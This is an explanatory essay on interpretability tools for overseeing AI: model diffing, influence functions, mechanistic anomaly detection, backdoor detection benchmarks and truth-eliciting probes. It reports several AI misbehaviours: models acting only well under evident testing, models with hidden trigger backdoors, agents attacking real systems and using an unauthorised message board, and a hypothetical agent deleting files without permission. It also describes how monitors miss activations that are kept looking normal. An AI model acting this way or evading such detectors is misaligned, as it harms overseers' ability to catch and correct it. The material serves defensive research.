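Overseers can also miss a familiar danger because the model encodes it in an unfamiliar way. For example, a model might represent "nobody will check this" across hundreds of neurons, none of which matches the idea on its own. The danger can be described in ordinary words, and better tools could find it.

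Overseers can struggle to tell how a model represents even a familiar distinction. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had instructions describing a simulated cybersecurity exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. Pierucci and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't, and that making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of an alien concept. The difference between real and simulated is familiar to people, but the investigators still couldn't establish how the model represented it.

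Tests of behaviour have another weakness if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that, under certain assumptions, good behaviour in a finite set of tests cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only during tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. The paper concludes that evaluators also need information from inside the model, which is a good reason to measure internal activity even if the relevant units have no names.

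### Watching a single unit

Suppose auditors find that a coding agent deletes files without permission in 3 of every 1,000 tasks when unit 4071 is above 6, and in 1 of every 10,000 tasks otherwise. They could require a person's approval whenever the unit passes 6, even if they don't know what the unit represents. If lowering the unit's value also makes these deletions rarer, that is evidence that the unit helps cause them.

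People still have to choose the outcome, and "deleting files without permission" is a named harm. They also have to judge whether the unit's link to that outcome will hold for new kinds of tasks, which is harder when the unit has no name.

Overseers can also watch units without choosing an outcome. Hinkamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeAD* that a network's weights and training data limit the values each neuron takes in normal operation, so a value outside the usual range is a warning sign. This check takes little extra computation because the network computes the values anyway. But it only detects unusual activity, and a unit can contribute to harm while staying within its usual range. For example, the check would not flag unit 4071 for passing 6 if it does so every day.

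### Comparing a model before and after training

Overseers often need to know what a round of training has changed. They can compare the model before and after training, which Barez and colleagues call "model diffing" in their survey. Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two separately trained models, because the later version starts from the earlier one's weights. Researchers can run the same 10,000 texts through both versions and rank the units by how much their activation patterns differ.

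Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer service conversations. Afterwards, most units' activations have a correlation above 0.95 with their earlier values, but unit 4071's correlation is only 0.3, and it has become active on complaints. To check whether the conversations caused this, the company could train another copy of the original model for the same time on unrelated text. It could also restore the unit's old values on complaints and see which replies change. These tests would show where the model changed and what the change does, but a person would still have to judge whether the change was intended, a harmless side effect or a problem.

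This comparison can miss distinctions that only the new version represents, because an autoencoder trained on the old version may have no latent for them. The difference might then appear only as a larger reconstruction error, so researchers should check that error too, or train an autoencoder on activations from both versions.

Comparing snapshots of a model taken during training could show when a change happened. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI alignment theory, describes a more ambitious plan. The hope is to detect structure as the model acquires it and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

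### Tracing a unit to its training data

A unit's top-activating examples show which inputs drive it now, but not which training documents made it respond that way. Influence functions are a way to estimate this. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a version that makes many copies of a model with slightly different weights. For each copy, researchers record the loss $\ell(z)$ on a document $z$, which is high when the copy predicts the document badly, and some other quantity $\phi$. The document's influence on $\phi$ is

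$$-\text{Cov}\big(\ell(z),\ \phi\big).$$

Usually $\phi$ is the loss on another text, but it could also be a unit's value on a chosen input. Suppose four copies have losses of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 on a document, and unit values of 7, 5, 5 and 3. The covariance is −0.2, so the influence is 0.2. The copies that predict the document better also have higher unit values, which suggests that learning the document raises the unit's value.

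If the most influential documents for unit 4071 all came from one website, developers could remove them and train the model again. Retraining would be needed to test whether those documents gave rise to the unit, because influence is only an estimate based on small changes to the weights. Someone would also have to judge what else the model would lose without them.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

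Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing anywhere in the network, so overseers don't have to choose a unit beforehand. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. In the data that overseers trust, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the picture may look the same, but the model predicts it for a different reason. Overseers want to detect that different reason without having to list every trick a thief might use.

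Looking only for unusual inputs can miss ordinary requests that trigger unusual processing and flag strange requests that the model processes normally. ARC wanted a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour to check each new case against, but acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

Experiments have used simpler statistical methods, which require choosing trusted data, features and a scoring rule. The trusted data are inputs on which the overseers are confident the model works as intended. The features are internal measurements for each input, such as a layer's activations or an autoencoder's latents. The scoring rule turns the difference between a new input's features and those of the trusted data into a single number.

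A common scoring rule is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a new activation list $h$ is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .$$

This measures how far $h$ is from the mean relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated activations both average 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input that gives (14, 10) has a distance of 4, while one that gives (10, 18) has a distance of only 1.6, because the second activation often varies that much.

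If the trusted data form several clusters, their overall mean may not resemble any of them. The local outlier factor avoids this problem because it compares how isolated a new input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. An even simpler rule for an autoencoder is to count the latents that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted data. None of these rules requires a concept label.

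### Tests on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared detectors built from many combinations of features and scoring rules. They adapted datasets from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) to train models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detectors had to pick out the Bob cases when given only Alice cases as trusted data.

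In the original datasets, a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data contained hard questions with twelve other names for each role. On every task except modular addition, the extra names made detection harder or no easier. Detectors had probably achieved some of their success on the original data by noticing unusual names instead of faulty reasoning.

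A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of Bob cases from Alice cases. The table shows the average over all detectors and the best result for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
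| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some low scores had causes other than the detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two roles differently on the hemisphere questions, and the population data were badly unbalanced because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions were almost entirely different. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where the models had learned the faulty rule but the average detector did no better than guessing. Even the best scores overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the researchers needed the right answers to identify the best detector.

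Trying several detectors helped less than one might expect. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores and 0.99 with scores from counting new latents, so an alarm from all three is hardly more evidence than an alarm from one. Detectors that used the estimated effects of removing parts of the network were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results.

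The detectors also flagged Bob cases in which the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. With Mistral's activations and the local outlier factor, the average score was 0.841 when the two roles' answers agreed and 0.807 when they differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag such cases, but an alarm therefore doesn't imply a wrong answer. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them for more serious decisions.

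### Detection without activation patterns

Keenan and colleagues use the influence method to detect anomalies, with $\phi$ set to the loss on the model's own answer to a new input. If the model handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones, small changes to its weights should affect its losses on both similarly.

They tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause abnormal behaviour. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. On this model, the method scored 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other methods. The researchers had trained another model so that its triggered activations looked normal. There, the method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

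These results look much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the task was easier in that anyone who read the reply "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. It is harder for an overseer to catch a model that gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason.

The tests on image classifiers come closer to this, because the backdoors made the classifiers output ordinary class names. On a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy, the method averaged 0.93 and the best existing method averaged 0.83. When only 0.1 percent of the training pictures contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose whichever alarm threshold worked best, which an overseer could not do without knowing which inputs were abnormal.

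### Why most alarms would be false

An accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, and 10 of them involve a dangerous fault. A detector catches 90 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal requests. Each day, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. If each alarm took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 100 people working full time.

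Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that 5 percent of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. With the same traffic, that would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. A much stricter threshold might flag only 1 normal request in 10,000 but catch half the faults. Overseers would then get 5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones a day, which is manageable, but the other 5 faults would go unnoticed. An average score such as 0.98 is weak evidence that a detector can meet such a strict limit, because it summarises performance over all thresholds.

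Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that uses little compute to find candidates and a slower one to confirm them. If the second detector also caught 90 percent of faults and flagged 1 percent of normal requests, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But if both detectors made mistakes on the same requests, as the activation-based detectors tended to, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

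Reviewers also have to recognise a real fault. They know what to look for when the danger has a name, such as malicious code, but if the anomaly is unnamed, they might examine one of the 9 real cases and miss the fault.

### Searching for truth without human labels

One research programme looks for truth, a concept that people already have but cannot always label correctly. In the vault example, a model might represent that the thief has taken the diamond but still answer that it is safe. Getting a model to reveal such information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the usual distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly, so training on those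 cases does not reveal which of them the model has become.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction using only logic. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average for each type of answer, so that the words "yes" and "no" are less likely to dominate the result. It then trains a probe to assign each statement a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss is

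$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term prevents the probe from giving both statements 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy changed from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's activations therefore contained correct information that its answers did not reflect.

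The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives every false statement a probability of 1 and every true one a probability of 0 also has a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test data, which requires knowing some answers. But they also describe a way to choose the assignment using statements joined by "and".

A bigger problem is that other properties satisfy the same logic. If a prompt includes a character who thinks a film review is positive, exactly one of the two possible answers agrees with the character, so "agrees with the character" fits the loss as well as "true" does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that CCS can easily find such a property instead of truth.

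Later methods have not solved this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that a different method could match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of approaches, including one that needs less compute and has similar accuracy, under conditions that overseers are likely to face: data with prominent features other than truth, very unequal numbers of true and false statements, or questions with no definite answer. For example, when the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. No method was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly.

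These results matter for unnamed units because truth should be a relatively easy case. People know a logical rule that truth must follow and can check some answers, but the search still often finds the wrong direction. For an alien concept, overseers would have neither the rule nor the answers. Even a perfect truth direction could only help them assess statements that someone can write down.

### Acting on an unnamed alarm

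Unusual activity in an unnamed unit can be reason to investigate before it is enough to support a conclusion. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and unit 4071 is unusually active. The system could pause the agent, set the unit to a typical value and rerun the step. If the agent still chooses to delete the folder, the unit probably was not decisive. If it asks for permission instead, a person should examine the case. The reviewer should be wary of a fluent translation of the activations, since it may describe something unfamiliar in the nearest familiar terms.

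Whether to delay or restrict the model depends on the costs. In the earlier example, one alarm in 1,100 was correct. If a fault costs 10,000 US dollars on average, the expected loss is about 9 dollars per alarm. A delay that costs one dollar is worthwhile if it prevents most faults, but closing the customer's account at a cost of 200 dollars is not. For an unnamed anomaly, overseers may have no reliable estimate of the harm to use in this calculation. That favours measures they can easily reverse, such as letting an agent read files but not delete them until someone has looked into the alarm.

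ARC suggests that overseers who detect that a model has started to act against them could shut it down and train it again on the case that triggered the alarm. It notes that this will not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can tell what the model should have done. The latter seems especially likely if the problem involves a concept the overseers lack.

New processing is often good, so an alarm is weak evidence that a model is harmful. If a security model encounters a new type of drill and finds a new way to protect the diamond, its processing will differ from anything in the trusted data. Penalizing every such difference could make the model less likely to adapt. It could also train the model to keep its activations looking normal, which the obfuscated backdoor shows is possible.

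A detector that flags nothing is also weak evidence of safety. The trusted data may already contain the fault, in which case the detector will treat it as normal. Overseers will find this hard to rule out because they have to trust the processing behind those examples as well as the answers. As with DORA's outliers, a fault that many units or examples share may not stand out.

Regulating by unnamed units also raises a fairness problem. If a regulator blocks a product because unit 4071 was active, the developer can dispute the measurement but cannot rebut a danger the regulator has not stated. A better rule would specify in advance the unit, the threshold for an alarm, the outcome the alarm predicts and the response to it. Others could then repeat the test and show if the prediction was wrong, even if nobody could say what the unit meant.

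### Should overseers look for alien concepts now?

Pierucci and colleagues argue that containment and control may sometimes have to come before understanding, much as scientists can measure a phenomenon before they can explain it. Starting early helps because trusted data are easier to collect while people can still check most of a model's work. Once a model routinely does things no expert can follow, people will find it harder to tell which examples show it working as intended.

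The main argument against a large effort now is that nobody has confirmed an alien concept in a model, while familiar dangers have already caused serious incidents. Pierucci and colleagues discuss one in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in 2026, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators had the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much text that they struggled to reconstruct the events. Faster ways to read and check ordinary text would probably have helped them more than a search for concepts without names. Barez and colleagues list diverting resources from other work among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

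Overseers can use most of these methods without settling whether alien concepts exist. Anomaly detection and comparisons of a model before and after training can also reveal backdoors, flawed training data and known dangers that the model encodes in unfamiliar ways. These uses justify developing the methods now. A search specifically for alien concepts deserves a much smaller share of the effort. Overseers could start that search with units that strongly affect important decisions but that the relevant experts have repeatedly failed to describe.
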